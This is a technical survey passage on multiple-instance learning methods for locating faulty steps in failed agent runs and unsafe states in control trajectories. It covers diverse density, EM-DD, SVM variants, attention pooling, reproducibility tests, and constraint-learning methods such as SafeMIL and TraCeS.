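Learning from run labels can also take exponentially many examples when runs are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to gather their own data by trying actions. They construct a family of two-step problems in which the label is the sum of the two rewards, each reward depends on d features, and the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state. If the agent sees the reward for each step, on the order of d²/ε² runs are enough to get within ε of the best policy. The number of runs needed to get within 0.1 grows exponentially with d if the agent sees only the total.

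The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result does not show how it depends on the length of a run. The problem is as hard as a known one in which nearly every action gets zero reward and only those close to a hidden direction get more. With many features there are exponentially many clearly different directions to try, and most attempts give very little information about the hidden one.

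Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of runs needed grows only as H³/ε², multiplied by the coverage coefficient and by d, if a modest set of recorded states and actions could cover everything the agent's policies might do. Their algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan its exploration together, because an agent that first fits a reward function and then explores using it can get stuck repeating runs that never correct its mistake. Fitting rewards first works for Jia, Rakhlin and Xie because their data already exist and cover the relevant steps. A developer with a fixed set of logs can do the same only if the logs are varied enough to cover those steps.

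### The claimed ratio of n to log n

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that a learner needs about n/ln n times as many examples to learn to check chains of n reasoning steps if it has labels only on the outcomes rather than on each step. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. As Guo notes, this is compatible with the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which allows polynomial factors.

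The proof doesn't support the ratio, however. After T examples, the thesis bounds the error with step labels from above by

d n ln(T/n) / T

and the error with outcome labels from below by

d n ln(T) / T,

where d measures the flexibility of the rules for steps. Dividing the second by the first gives ln T / ln(T/n). For 20 steps and 10,000 examples this is 1.5, and it approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

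The longer proof in the appendix has weaker bounds, which show only that the error with outcome labels is at least about 1/log T times the error with step labels, so outcome labels could still be better. The sample sizes given next favour outcome labels by a logarithmic factor. Yet the proof's stated conclusion is that step labels are better by a factor of T/log T, where T is now the number of examples instead of the length of the chain.

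The argument for the lower bound also has a gap. It uses n reasoners whose final answers follow the same distribution, each with a higher error rate at a different hidden step, and assumes the learner can find that step by a kind of binary search. But the learner can't choose which steps to test, as it could in group testing. And because the final answers have the same distribution wherever the hidden step is, no number of them can reveal it, so the learner would have to read the chains.

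Guo's lower bound, which grows in proportion to n, also conflicts with Sabato and Tishby's theorem. Guo's learner only has to predict whether a chain reaches the right answer. If a chain does so exactly when all its steps are correct, then by the theorem the number of outcome labels needed grows with the logarithm of n.

Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on mathematics problems whose solutions average 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for errors in the step labels. Step labels may well have been that valuable on those problems, but the formula's agreement with the measurement doesn't replace the missing derivation.

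## The classical algorithms: from diverse density to attention

Most algorithms that researchers run on labelled bags have no such proofs. They provisionally select the instance responsible for each positive bag and fit a model to that selection. Several then use the model to improve the selection. How well this works on a log of failed runs depends on the first selection and on whether later rounds can correct it.

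### Diverse density

Maron and Lozano-Pérez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, treat each instance as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. They look for a target point that is close to at least one instance from every positive bag and far from every instance in the negative bags. They score each point by its *diverse density*, which increases with the number of different positive bags that have an instance nearby, so fifty similar steps in one failed run count for little more than one step.

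The chance that instance xⱼ matches the target is

pⱼ = exp(−‖xⱼ − t‖²),

which is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of t is a product with one factor for each run:

- a failed run contributes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ);
- a successful run contributes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The factor for a failed run is a *noisy-OR*, the chance that at least one step matches if each step matches independently with its own probability. If every p is 0 or 1, it becomes the ordinary OR. (Some methods for control tasks apply a noisy-OR over time.)

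To score the step types A to F from the running example, let p be 1 for two steps of the same type and 0.1, chosen arbitrarily, for two steps of different types. Runs 1 and 3 failed and contain both D and E, so each run multiplies both their scores by 1. Run 2 succeeded with three steps of other types, so it multiplies both scores by 0.9³, or about 0.73. D and E are therefore tied after run 3. Run 4 succeeded with A and E. It multiplies D's score by 0.9² and E's by zero, because one of its steps is of type E.

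| Type | After run 3 | After run 4 | After run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D's score falls with each success even though nothing counts against D, so only the comparison between types is meaningful.

After run 4, the labels were still consistent with two explanations, D alone or D together with F. The basic score covers only single targets, so it can't be used to evaluate the pair. Maron and Lozano-Pérez also describe a version with two targets, in which a step's p is the larger of its chances of matching each one. The pair then scores 0.59 after run 4, exactly the same as D alone, and falls to zero after run 5.

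Successful runs affect the score most, as the standard assumption implies they should, and this makes the method fragile. Maron and Lozano-Pérez point out that a single badly placed negative instance is enough to lower a candidate's score. If an agent takes a step of type D, repairs the damage and succeeds, D's score drops to zero and stays there. A run that fails without D, perhaps because a server was down, lowers D's score less. A four-step run of this kind multiplies it by 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

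Long runs cause a different problem, because the noisy-OR combines many weak similarities to D into a high probability. A failed run of 20 steps without D contributes a factor of 0.88, nearly as much as if it contained D.

With real measurements there is no short list of types to score, so the algorithm has to search. It starts at every instance of every positive bag and climbs towards higher scores, because one of these instances is probably close to the best point. It also learns a weight for each measurement. On the musk molecules, usually fewer than half of the 166 measurements got a weight above zero. In an artificial test, Maron and Lozano-Pérez scattered 50 points per bag over a square and made a bag positive if any point landed in a central square covering 0.25% of the area. Five positive and five negative bags were enough for the highest peak to fall inside the central square. They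 note that chance clusters of points produced other peaks, and that with worse luck one of those could have been the highest.

### Choosing one culprit per run

*EM-DD* replaces the noisy-OR with a single suspect from each bag. Zhang and Goldman, in *EM-DD*, treat the identity of the responsible instance as missing data and alternate between two steps:

1. Given the current target, pick the instance in each bag that matches it best.
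2. Discard all the other instances, and find the target that best explains the bag labels from the picked ones.

The algorithm repeats these steps until the score stops improving. It has to stop because there are only finitely many ways to pick one instance per bag. Since the score now uses only the best match in each bag, a failed run without D gets a factor of 0.1 however long it is, which removes the problem with long runs. EM-DD also ran over 10 times faster than diverse density on the smaller musk data set and over 100 times faster on the larger one, where each molecule has many more shapes.

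The drawback is that the algorithm discards evidence at every round. Suppose it starts from E after run 4 of the example. It picks E from runs 1, 3 and 4. Because run 4 succeeded, E now fits the labels poorly and the search has to move. But the algorithm has discarded D, so it has no evidence favouring D over F. If it had started from D, it would have stayed there. Zhang and Goldman therefore start from many instances and keep the best result.

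Choosing among starting points led to a well-known error in EM-DD's published results. Its reported accuracy on the two musk data sets was 96.8 and 96.0 percent, far above any earlier result. In *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann noted that the published procedure seemed to choose the starting point by its error on the test molecules. When they corrected this, accuracy fell to 84.8 and 84.9 percent. A developer who tries many starting points on a small log of runs can make the same mistake, and needs to hold back some runs to test the one chosen.

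EM-DD assumes that the instance that best matches the target also determines the bag's label. *EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) separates these roles for bags with numerical labels, using one function to select the active instance and another to give its value. In its example, a coloured item's hue determines whether it is selected, and its lightness determines the label.

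### Trajectories as bags: what successes share

In an early application of diverse density to trajectories, McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to find useful intermediate goals by itself. In their grid worlds, rooms connect through doorways and the agent has to reach a goal in another room. A trajectory is a bag of the positions the agent visited, and it is positive if the agent reached the goal. Successful paths may wander anywhere inside a room, but they all pass through the doorway, so the doorway gets a high diverse density. The agent then learns a routine for reaching the doorway. This made it learn the original task faster, and it could reuse the routine on related tasks.

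Here "positive" means success, whereas in a search for faults it means failure. This labelling fits the standard assumption badly. That assumption is an OR over instances, so visiting the doorway would be enough for success, when it is only necessary. If an agent goes through the doorway and then runs out of time, its trajectory is a negative bag that contains the doorway, and one such bag can reduce the doorway's score to zero.

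The early experiments avoided this by using only successful trajectories. But the start and the goal are in every successful trajectory too, and positions around them scored higher than the doorway, so the researchers had to exclude those areas by hand. Failed trajectories would have ruled out the start automatically, since they all contain it.

Faults suit the multiple-instance model better because a fault is assumed to be sufficient for failure, so a single successful run rules out as a fault any step that all the runs share.

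### Relabelling until nothing changes

Andrews and colleagues adapted the *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. A step x gets the score w·x + b, and a positive score means "faulty". An ordinary support vector machine needs a label yᵢ for every step, 1 for faulty and −1 for innocent. Their first method, *mi-SVM*, treats the labels in failed runs as unknowns and chooses them together with w and b. It minimises

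½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A small ‖w‖ means a wide gap, ξᵢ measures how far step i is from being on the right side of it, and C sets how heavily such violations are penalized. Every step in a successful run must have the label −1, and every failed run must have at least one step labelled 1. Without the second rule, labelling every step −1 would satisfy the constraints. But the rule also forces at least one step to be labelled 1 when a run failed for some outside reason.

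Finding the best labels exactly takes too long even for data sets of moderate size, so Andrews and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Label every step in a failed run as faulty.
2. Train the classifier on these labels.
3. Relabel each step in the failed runs by the sign of its score. If a run has no faulty step left, mark its highest-scoring step as faulty.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no label changes.

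A wrong initial label can persist. In the five-run example, with a separate weight for each step type and a large C, E starts with two "faulty" labels, from runs 1 and 3, and one "innocent" label, from run 4. Because most of its labels are "faulty", E gets a positive score, and relabelling doesn't change its labels. A and B each have one "faulty" label and two "innocent" ones, so their "faulty" labels switch to "innocent". The procedure ends with both D and E classified as faulty, although run 4 shows that E is innocent. Classifying only D as faulty would satisfy every constraint and give a lower value of the quantity being minimised, but the procedure never reaches that solution.

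Sabato and Tishby's reduction gives more weight to the steps of successful runs, which fixes this case. With runs of up to four steps, the one "innocent" label for E would count four times and outweigh the other two labels.

*MI-SVM* keeps only one step, which Andrews and colleagues call the *witness*, from each failed run. It first trains the classifier using the average of all the steps in each failed run as the witness, then takes the highest-scoring step as the new witness, retrains, and repeats. The run's other steps then have no influence on the training. On the five runs this gives the right answer, because D is part of both failed runs' averages and occurs in no success. In a run of 200 steps, one fault would hardly affect the average, so the first classifier would have much less evidence of it.

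Andrews and colleagues recommend mi-SVM for classifying instances and MI-SVM for classifying bags. Both got stuck in local optima in their tests, where the result changed with how many labels they updated per round. The musk results show no clear winner:

| Method | Accuracy, smaller set | Accuracy, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Best rectangle method of Dietterich and colleagues | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Diverse density | 88.9% | 82.5% |
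| EM-DD, corrected | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| mi-SVM | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| MI-SVM | 77.9% | 84.3% |

The rectangle method's figures are probably too high, because its designers tuned it on test data from the smaller set. All the figures are for whole molecules, so this benchmark, which nearly every early paper used, couldn't show whether an algorithm had found the right shape. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) observed that most algorithms had by then shifted from telling instances apart to telling bags apart.

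### Pooling in neural networks

A neural network can learn from bags without an explicit alternation. It processes each step separately, combines the results with a *pooling function*, and compares the combined prediction with the run's label. Training then adjusts all the parts together. If the network gives each step a probability pₖ of being faulty, the simplest choices are

- *max pooling*: p(B) = max(p₁, …, pₙ);
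- *mean pooling*: p(B) = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.

Max pooling applies the standard assumption to probabilities instead of labels. Mean pooling fits that assumption poorly, because one certain fault among 100 steps that look correct gives a run only about a 1 percent predicted chance of failure. But max pooling trains on only one step at a time, the one with the highest score, so it can repeat the lock-in of MI-SVM. It can also collapse altogether on reasoning chains, and softmax-weighted pooling is one alternative.

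The concentration also has an advantage when only a few steps matter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, compares the squared size of the training signal under the two rules. If s of a bag's T instances are active, the squared size is larger under max pooling by a factor of at least the order of (T/s)². With two active steps in 100, the factor is at least 2,500 times some constant.

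Ilse and colleagues proposed a rule that the network can learn. Instead of a probability, each step gets an *embedding* hₖ, a list of numbers that describes it. *Attention pooling* takes a weighted average of the embeddings,

z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ,

and a further network g turns z into a prediction for the run. The weights come from

aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V hⱼ)),

where w and V are learned. They are all positive and add up to 1.

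Attention pooling did about as well as earlier methods on the musk data and better on images. On the 100 images of colon tissue, it classified 90 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for max pooling of patch scores and 77 percent for mean pooling. In an example bag of 13 handwritten digits, labelled by whether it contained a 9, attention pooling gave every 9 a high weight. A map of the weights on a tissue image largely matched the cells that experts had marked, while max pooling picked out only a few of them.

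### Why a high weight is no verdict

Ilse and colleagues call the attention weights a proxy for instance scores. A weight differs from a score in several ways that matter for finding a fault, so reading the weights as a list of steps likely to have caused the failure takes more care than the digit example seems to suggest.

The weights in every run add up to 1, so even in a successful run, where no step is faulty, some step must get at least an average weight. A step's contribution to z also depends on its embedding. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and a higher z means a higher chance of failure. A step with weight 0.9 and embedding 0.1 adds 0.09 to z, while a step with weight 0.1 and embedding 5 adds 0.5, so the step with the lower weight contributes more to the prediction of failure. If a step's embedding is negative, a high weight on it lowers the predicted chance of failure.

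Tests against expert markings give mixed results. *SGPMIL* (2025) compared attention scores with annotated regions of tissue slides. On one data set, BRACS, three attention-based models, including the one by Ilse and colleagues, located the marked regions no better than chance. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) shows slides where two models gave high attention to healthy patches, and one where no method located the whole cancerous area. Its method gives each patch a distribution of attention values instead of a single value, and a doctor can treat a wide spread as a sign that the highlighted area may be wrong.

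A developer can still use attention weights to decide which steps of a failed trajectory to inspect first. Confirming that a step caused the failure takes other evidence, such as a rerun without that step.

### Which pooling rules can learn about steps

Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), tried to determine from the pooling rule alone whether a network can learn instance labels. Let H_inst be the set of rules that can predict an instance's label from its own features, and H_add the set of rules that elements outside the instance add to its prediction. Their necessary condition is that H_add is a subset of H_inst. Roughly, the rest of the bag must not add any rule for predicting a step's label that the step's own features couldn't express.

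Attention pooling violates the condition because each weight depends on every step in the run and multiplies the embedding before the network makes a prediction. *Additive pooling* applies g to each weighted embedding separately and adds up the results, but it also violates the condition because the weight is still inside g. *Conjunctive pooling* satisfies the condition because it first predicts from the step's own embedding and then applies the weight to the prediction. The table gives macro-F1, the F-score averaged over classes, on synthetic images of digits.

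| Rule | Run's prediction | Macro-F1 on bags | Macro-F1 on instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | g(Σ aₖhₖ) | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Additive | Σ g(aₖhₖ) | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conjunctive | Σ aₖg(hₖ) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Attention pooling was the best of these three at predicting bag labels but only half as good as conjunctive pooling on instances. A developer who chose a model by its run-level accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one for finding faults.

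Jang and Kwon also conclude that pooling plain instance scores, without attention, can learn instance labels if the instances are independent, but not in general. They claim that conjunctive pooling succeeds even when instances depend on each other. That can't be true of every collection of runs, because no pooling rule could succeed on Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, in which every run fails. The proofs assume that the lowest achievable error on bags is a weighted sum of the lowest achievable errors on instances, and the training examples for an instance carry the bag's label. The condition is more useful for rejecting designs than certifying them. Even under conjunctive pooling, a step with almost no weight gets almost no training signal, so its score may be arbitrary.

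The condition raises a practical question for agents, because whether a step is faulty often depends on earlier steps. In an experiment on time series, Jang and Kwon gave a conjunctive model extra information about position and measured how well it ranked the responsible time points, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The plain model scored 0.68. Adding a recurrent network, which reads the series in order, lowered the score to 0.52 when the network informed the predictions and raised it to 0.71 when it informed only the attention weights. But when the prediction itself must depend on earlier steps, using prefixes as instances allows this without breaking the condition.

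*LadderMIL* (2025) uses Jang and Kwon's condition to argue that its model can learn instance labels. *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* (Du, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that combining embeddings can degrade what a network learns about instances, and proposes working with probabilities instead.

### Failure as the absence of a good sign

*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests whether popular networks obey the standard assumption that a bag's label is the OR of its instance labels, so only the presence of something can make a bag positive. In the training set, every negative bag contains a conspicuous "poison" instance that never occurs in positive bags, while positive bags contain a real signal that is slightly harder to detect. A model can therefore fit the training data while violating the assumption,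 by labelling a bag positive because the poison is absent. In the test set, the poison appears in the positive bags instead.

Suppose every successful run in an agent's log includes a step where the agent asks the user for confirmation, and no failed run does. A model could learn to spot the faulty deletions or to predict failure whenever the confirmation is missing. If the agent later starts asking for confirmation in runs where it also makes a faulty deletion, a model that learned to spot the deletions still predicts failure, but one that relied on the missing confirmation predicts success.

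A model fails the test if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 afterwards. The results were stark:

| Model | AUC in training | AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (max pooling of instance scores) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CausalMIL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mi-SVM and MI-SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention pooling | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GNN-MIL (a graph network) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

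An AUC of zero means the model ranked every negative bag above every positive one. Max pooling is safe because adding a step can only raise a run's predicted chance of failure or leave it unchanged, so a reassuring step can't cancel a fault. Weighted averages, including conjunctive pooling, don't guarantee this. With conjunctive pooling, the network can still put nearly all the weight on the confirmation step, score that step as innocent and score every other step as faulty. It would then predict the training runs correctly while labelling nearly every innocent step as faulty.

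Some agents fail because they left out a step, such as saving a file. Attention pooling can represent such an omission, but max pooling over single steps can't. The developer could instead use prefixes of the trajectory as instances, so that "closed the editor without having saved" becomes a faulty instance. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) acknowledges that models which break the assumption may do better in some circumstances. But it adds that most deep methods, including newly published ones, still break it, and presents one meant to respect it.

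Raff and Holt stress that passing the test doesn't prove that a model is sound. A method that gives every instance its bag's label, and so ignores the standard assumption, passed with an AUC of 0.998. They also built two tests in which a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, as in the example of the leaked customer records. No model did well on all three tests. mi-Net's AUC fell to zero on one of the two-instance tests, as one might expect of a model designed for single faults. Attention pooling scored 1.00 on that test but 0.48 on the other, where the number of repeats changed between training and testing.

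None of the three tests covered dependence between instances. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) provides artificial data with dependent instances. Such data is closer to an agent's trajectory, where each step responds to the one before.

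## Control tasks: finding unsafe states from rejected trajectories

The states in a control trajectory depend on one another, because a robot's position and speed at one moment limit what they can be at the next. In a simulation, researchers usually know exactly which states are unsafe, so they can check whether a method found them. The methods in this section learn from whole trajectories marked as unsafe or undesirable. Most of their designers mainly want a robot that behaves safely, so not all of them run this check.

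### Every map that fits the data

Suppose an expert drives a robot across a room by the shortest allowed route. If the route bends around a patch of floor, something about that patch must have ruled out the straight line. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turn this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the learner knows how the robot can move and what the expert was minimising, such as path length. Any shorter route the robot could have taken must then be unsafe, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

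The algorithm infers which trajectories are unsafe without being given labels, and the inference is certain only if the expert's route was the best one allowed. To find lower-cost trajectories, it treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. It moves a random distance in a random direction, staying among the trajectories that are possible and lower-cost than the expert's, and then repeats this from the new point.

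The next step is to divide the floor into G cells. Each cell z has an unknown value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The *integer program*, a search for whole numbers that meet a list of conditions, is to find values such that

- for every safe trajectory, the values of its cells add up to 0;
- for every unsafe trajectory, the values of its cells add up to at least 1.

This is the standard assumption with cells in place of step types. The sum is at least 1 exactly when the OR of the values is 1. There may be many solutions, and each is a map of the unsafe region that is consistent with all the data.

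In one example, the floor is a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, which gives 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps before any data. Chou and colleagues counted how many maps still fitted the data after each of four expert demonstrations, with and without the rejected trajectories.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the safe trajectories | Maps that fit the unsafe ones too |
|---|---|---|
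| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations pass through 17 of the 25 cells, so those are safe. Each of the other eight could be safe or unsafe, so the safe trajectories alone leave 2⁸ = 256 possible maps. The unsafe trajectories prove that six of the eight are unsafe. At least one of the last two must also be unsafe, but we can't tell which, because the lower-cost trajectories that could have shown this all pass through both cells. This is the co-occurrence problem again, and more demonstrations on this grid wouldn't solve it.

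### Proving that a cell is unsafe

Chou and colleagues call a cell *guaranteed unsafe* if it is unsafe in every map that fits the data. Listing all the maps could take far too long, so they test one cell at a time. They assume the cell is safe and ask the solver for a map that fits the data. If none exists, the cell must be unsafe. This takes at most G searches, which can run in parallel.

This test has a shortcut. If the labels are consistent, marking every unvisited cell as unsafe always satisfies the program. Changing one of those cells to safe causes a contradiction only if some unsafe trajectory contains no other unvisited cell. A cell is therefore guaranteed unsafe exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some unsafe trajectory. The same reasoning, applied to run 1, showed that D was faulty in the five-run example.

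An unsafe trajectory is also more informative when it has fewer suspect cells. One with ten suspects rules out only one map in 1,024, while one with a single suspect rules out half of them. Chou and colleagues therefore sample whole new trajectories and also change short pieces of a demonstration while keeping most of it fixed. If the new trajectory is unsafe and only one point has changed, that point must be unsafe. The same reasoning applies to two runs that differ in one step, but here the algorithm can construct the second run without driving the robot.

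Even so, most of a large obstacle cannot be proven unsafe. We can prove a state unsafe only if we know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, including the ones just before and after it. The unsafe state must therefore lie within one time step's travel of a safe state. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, such data can never prove that points more than half a metre inside an obstacle are unsafe, because any trajectory through those points also includes other unsafe states that could explain the failure. With continuous paths, the provable region shrinks to the obstacle's boundary.

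The method often can't prove even that much. Along a long straight wall, every shorter route through the obstacle has several points inside it, so the method can't prove that any particular one is unsafe. To fill the gaps, Chou and colleagues add a preference for smooth maps, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same value. With the simplest robot dynamics, this recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error, but a map chosen this way is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

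The guarantee can also fail because the car moves continuously but the algorithm stores its position only at certain moments. If the stored points skip the unsafe cell, a safe cell may be the only remaining candidate for the unsafe one. This happened in one of the car experiments, where the algorithm marked a patch of safe floor as guaranteed unsafe. If a later demonstration passes through such a cell, the algorithm discards the unsafe trajectory that caused the contradiction.

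Chou and colleagues used probabilities for human demonstrations in a driving simulator, because people rarely drive optimally. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90 percent of the cost of the human's route, and as less likely to be unsafe the closer its cost came to the human's. The error in the map was the largest of all their experiments.

A better choice of instance can make up for scarce data. In another test, a robot crosses hilly terrain and slips where the slope is 0.05 or more. If the instances were positions, the learner would need separate evidence about each hillside. Chou and colleagues instead used slope bands 0.005 wide as instances, and recovered the limit exactly from a single safe trajectory. The same slope occurs in many places, so what the robot did in one place is evidence about the others. This approach required knowing in advance that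 safety depended on slope.

### Unsafe trajectories by guesswork

The grid becomes impractical when a state has many measurements, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) replaces the grid with a neural network. States in the expert's demonstrations are labelled positive, meaning safe, and all other states are unlabelled.

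The method trains a policy to maximize reward without entering the region currently believed to be unsafe. If a run earns more than the expert did from the same starting point, the method treats it as unsafe, on the assumption that it broke a rule the expert was obeying. The states in that run that are far from any the expert visited are selected as the likely causes. The network learns to separate these states from the expert's, the policy adapts to the new boundary, and the cycle repeats.

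This method identifies unsafe states by their distance from the states the expert visited, whereas Chou and colleagues used sole suspects. Distance always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a threshold the user has to choose. If the threshold is close to zero, nearly every state the expert didn't visit counts as unsafe.

### Averaging over bags of trajectories

Burnwal and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the expert's goal. In their setting, 50 trajectories are labelled *non-preferred*, meaning that they earn a high reward but break a safety rule. Another 200 are an unlabelled mixture of preferred and non-preferred trajectories. The learner is given neither the rewards nor the rule, and can't collect more data. No trajectory is certified as safe, so the learner can't establish that any particular step is safe.

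SafeMIL compares the two collections by drawing bags of K trajectories, with K = 128 in the main experiments. The negative bag comes entirely from the non-preferred set, and the other bag comes from the unlabelled set. If a share α of the unlabelled set is preferred, the second bag contains at least one preferred trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. For α = 0.1, this probability is 57 percent with eight trajectories and almost 100 percent with 128.

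A network gives each state-action pair a cost ĉ between 0 and 1, where a higher cost means more risk. The score of a bag is the average total cost of its trajectories,

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γᵗ ĉ(s_t, a_t),

where γ = 0.99 gives slightly less weight to later steps. Training draws one bag of each kind and minimises

−log [exp(Score(B_n)) / (exp(Score(B_n)) + exp(Score(B_u)))],

where B_n is the negative bag and B_u the unlabelled one. The loss is small when the negative bag has a much higher score.

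Burnwal and colleagues justify large bags by the chance that the unlabelled bag contains a preferred trajectory. By that reasoning one preferred trajectory is enough, but the score is an average over the bag, and the averaging seems to matter more. In the Swimmer task, non-preferred trajectories have a mean true cost of about 167 and preferred ones about 10. A single preferred trajectory in a bag of 128 therefore lowers the average by only about 1.2, which ordinary variation among the other 127 could easily hide. Large bags help because their averages reliably reflect the proportion of preferred trajectories.

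For very large bags, the difference between the scores depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs in the two collections. The loss is lowest when ĉ is near 1 for every pair that is more common in the non-preferred trajectories and near 0 for every pair that is less common there. A high learned cost therefore means that a pair is typical of non-preferred trajectories, even if the pair is safe. For example, a harmless recovery manoeuvre gets a high cost if it mostly follows violations.

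In practice, the bags contain short pieces of trajectories, five or ten steps long. Some pieces of a non-preferred trajectory are safe, so their label is wrong. Averaging over 128 pieces makes these wrong labels tolerable. Results on the Swimmer task hardly changed whether the pieces were one, five or ten steps long.

The last stage is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded trajectories. SafeMIL copies the unlabelled set, but gives each trajectory the weight

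w(τ) = exp(−(total learned cost of τ)/β),

with β = 0.5. A trajectory with a total cost of 1 gets a weight of 0.14, and one with a total cost of 3 gets 0.002, so the policy mostly imitates the trajectories that look safe. Weighting each state-action pair by 1 − ĉ instead gave similar results on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues tried it. For this purpose the learner only has to rank trajectories correctly, which it can do without knowing which steps were unsafe.

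They tested the policies on six simulated tasks. In three, a walking or swimming robot should move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three, a small robot has to navigate without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles. One of the four baselines simply copied all the unlabelled trajectories, and the other three (SafeDICE and adapted versions of DWBC and T-REX) also used the non-preferred ones. The table gives each policy's true cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the real costs and rewards, so lower is safer.

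| Task | Plain copying | Best of the four baselines | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four of the six tasks. Its reward was close to or above the reference policy's on every task except Swimmer, where it reached 87 percent of the reference. On Point-Circle2, its excess cost was eight times that of the T-REX variant. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline across the six tasks, but that median gives little information about a task like Point-Circle2.

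The speed-limit tasks may suit the method particularly well. The violation is speeding, which probably shows at nearly every step of a rejected trajectory, so comparing how common each state-action pair is would be enough to find it. The simulators record the true cost of every step, but the reported results cover only how the policies behaved and don't compare ĉ with those costs.

### A probability that can only fall

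Frequencies don't capture the order of the steps. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use a network that processes the steps in order. They assume that once a trajectory becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. In their benchmarks, each unsafe step adds 1 to a total, and a trajectory becomes unacceptable when its total passes 25. The learner is given neither the amount each step adds nor the limit.

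No single step causes such a failure, so the standard assumption doesn't hold when the instances are steps. It holds when they are prefixes, because a trajectory has failed exactly when one of its prefixes has passed the limit.

The network estimates the probability that no violation has occurred so far. Each step gets a *credit*, which is the factor by which that step changes the estimate. If the probability is 0.9 after step 30 and 0.45 after step 31, step 31 has a credit of 0.5. A credit near 1 means that the step made little difference, and a low credit marks a suspect. Multiplying the credits gives the estimate for the whole trajectory:

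P(no violation) = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T.

This has the form of a noisy-OR over time, except that each factor can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The network can't produce a credit above 1, so the estimate can never rise. Training adjusts the credits until their products match the labels.

To train a policy, Low and colleagues require that a share d of its trajectories be acceptable, usually 90 percent. Standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning need a cost that adds up over steps, whereas credits multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With −log c_t as the cost of step t, the policy maximises its reward subject to

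average over trajectories of Σ_t (−log c_t) ≤ −log d.

For d = 0.9 the budget on the right is about 0.105.

This condition is stricter than the original one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. A policy that stays within the budget therefore also has an average predicted probability of at least d. Whether its trajectories really are acceptable that often depends on the predictions being right. Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two conditions. If p is the predicted probability for a trajectory and is never below ε, then

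log(average of p) − average of log p ≤ Var(p) / (2ε²).

Suppose 95 percent of a policy's trajectories have p = 0.99 and the other 5 percent have p = 0.01. The average p is 0.94, so the policy meets the original requirement. But the average cost is 0.24, more than twice the budget, so the algorithm rejects the policy. The true gap is 0.18, while the bound allows up to 228. The bound is even looser for long trajectories, because the method only requires each log-credit to be at least −7, so ε can be as small as e⁻⁷ᵀ. Low and colleagues accept that the bound isn't numerically tight. Overestimating the gap does no harm in itself, but the true gap can make the policy more cautious than necessary.

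### How well the credits work

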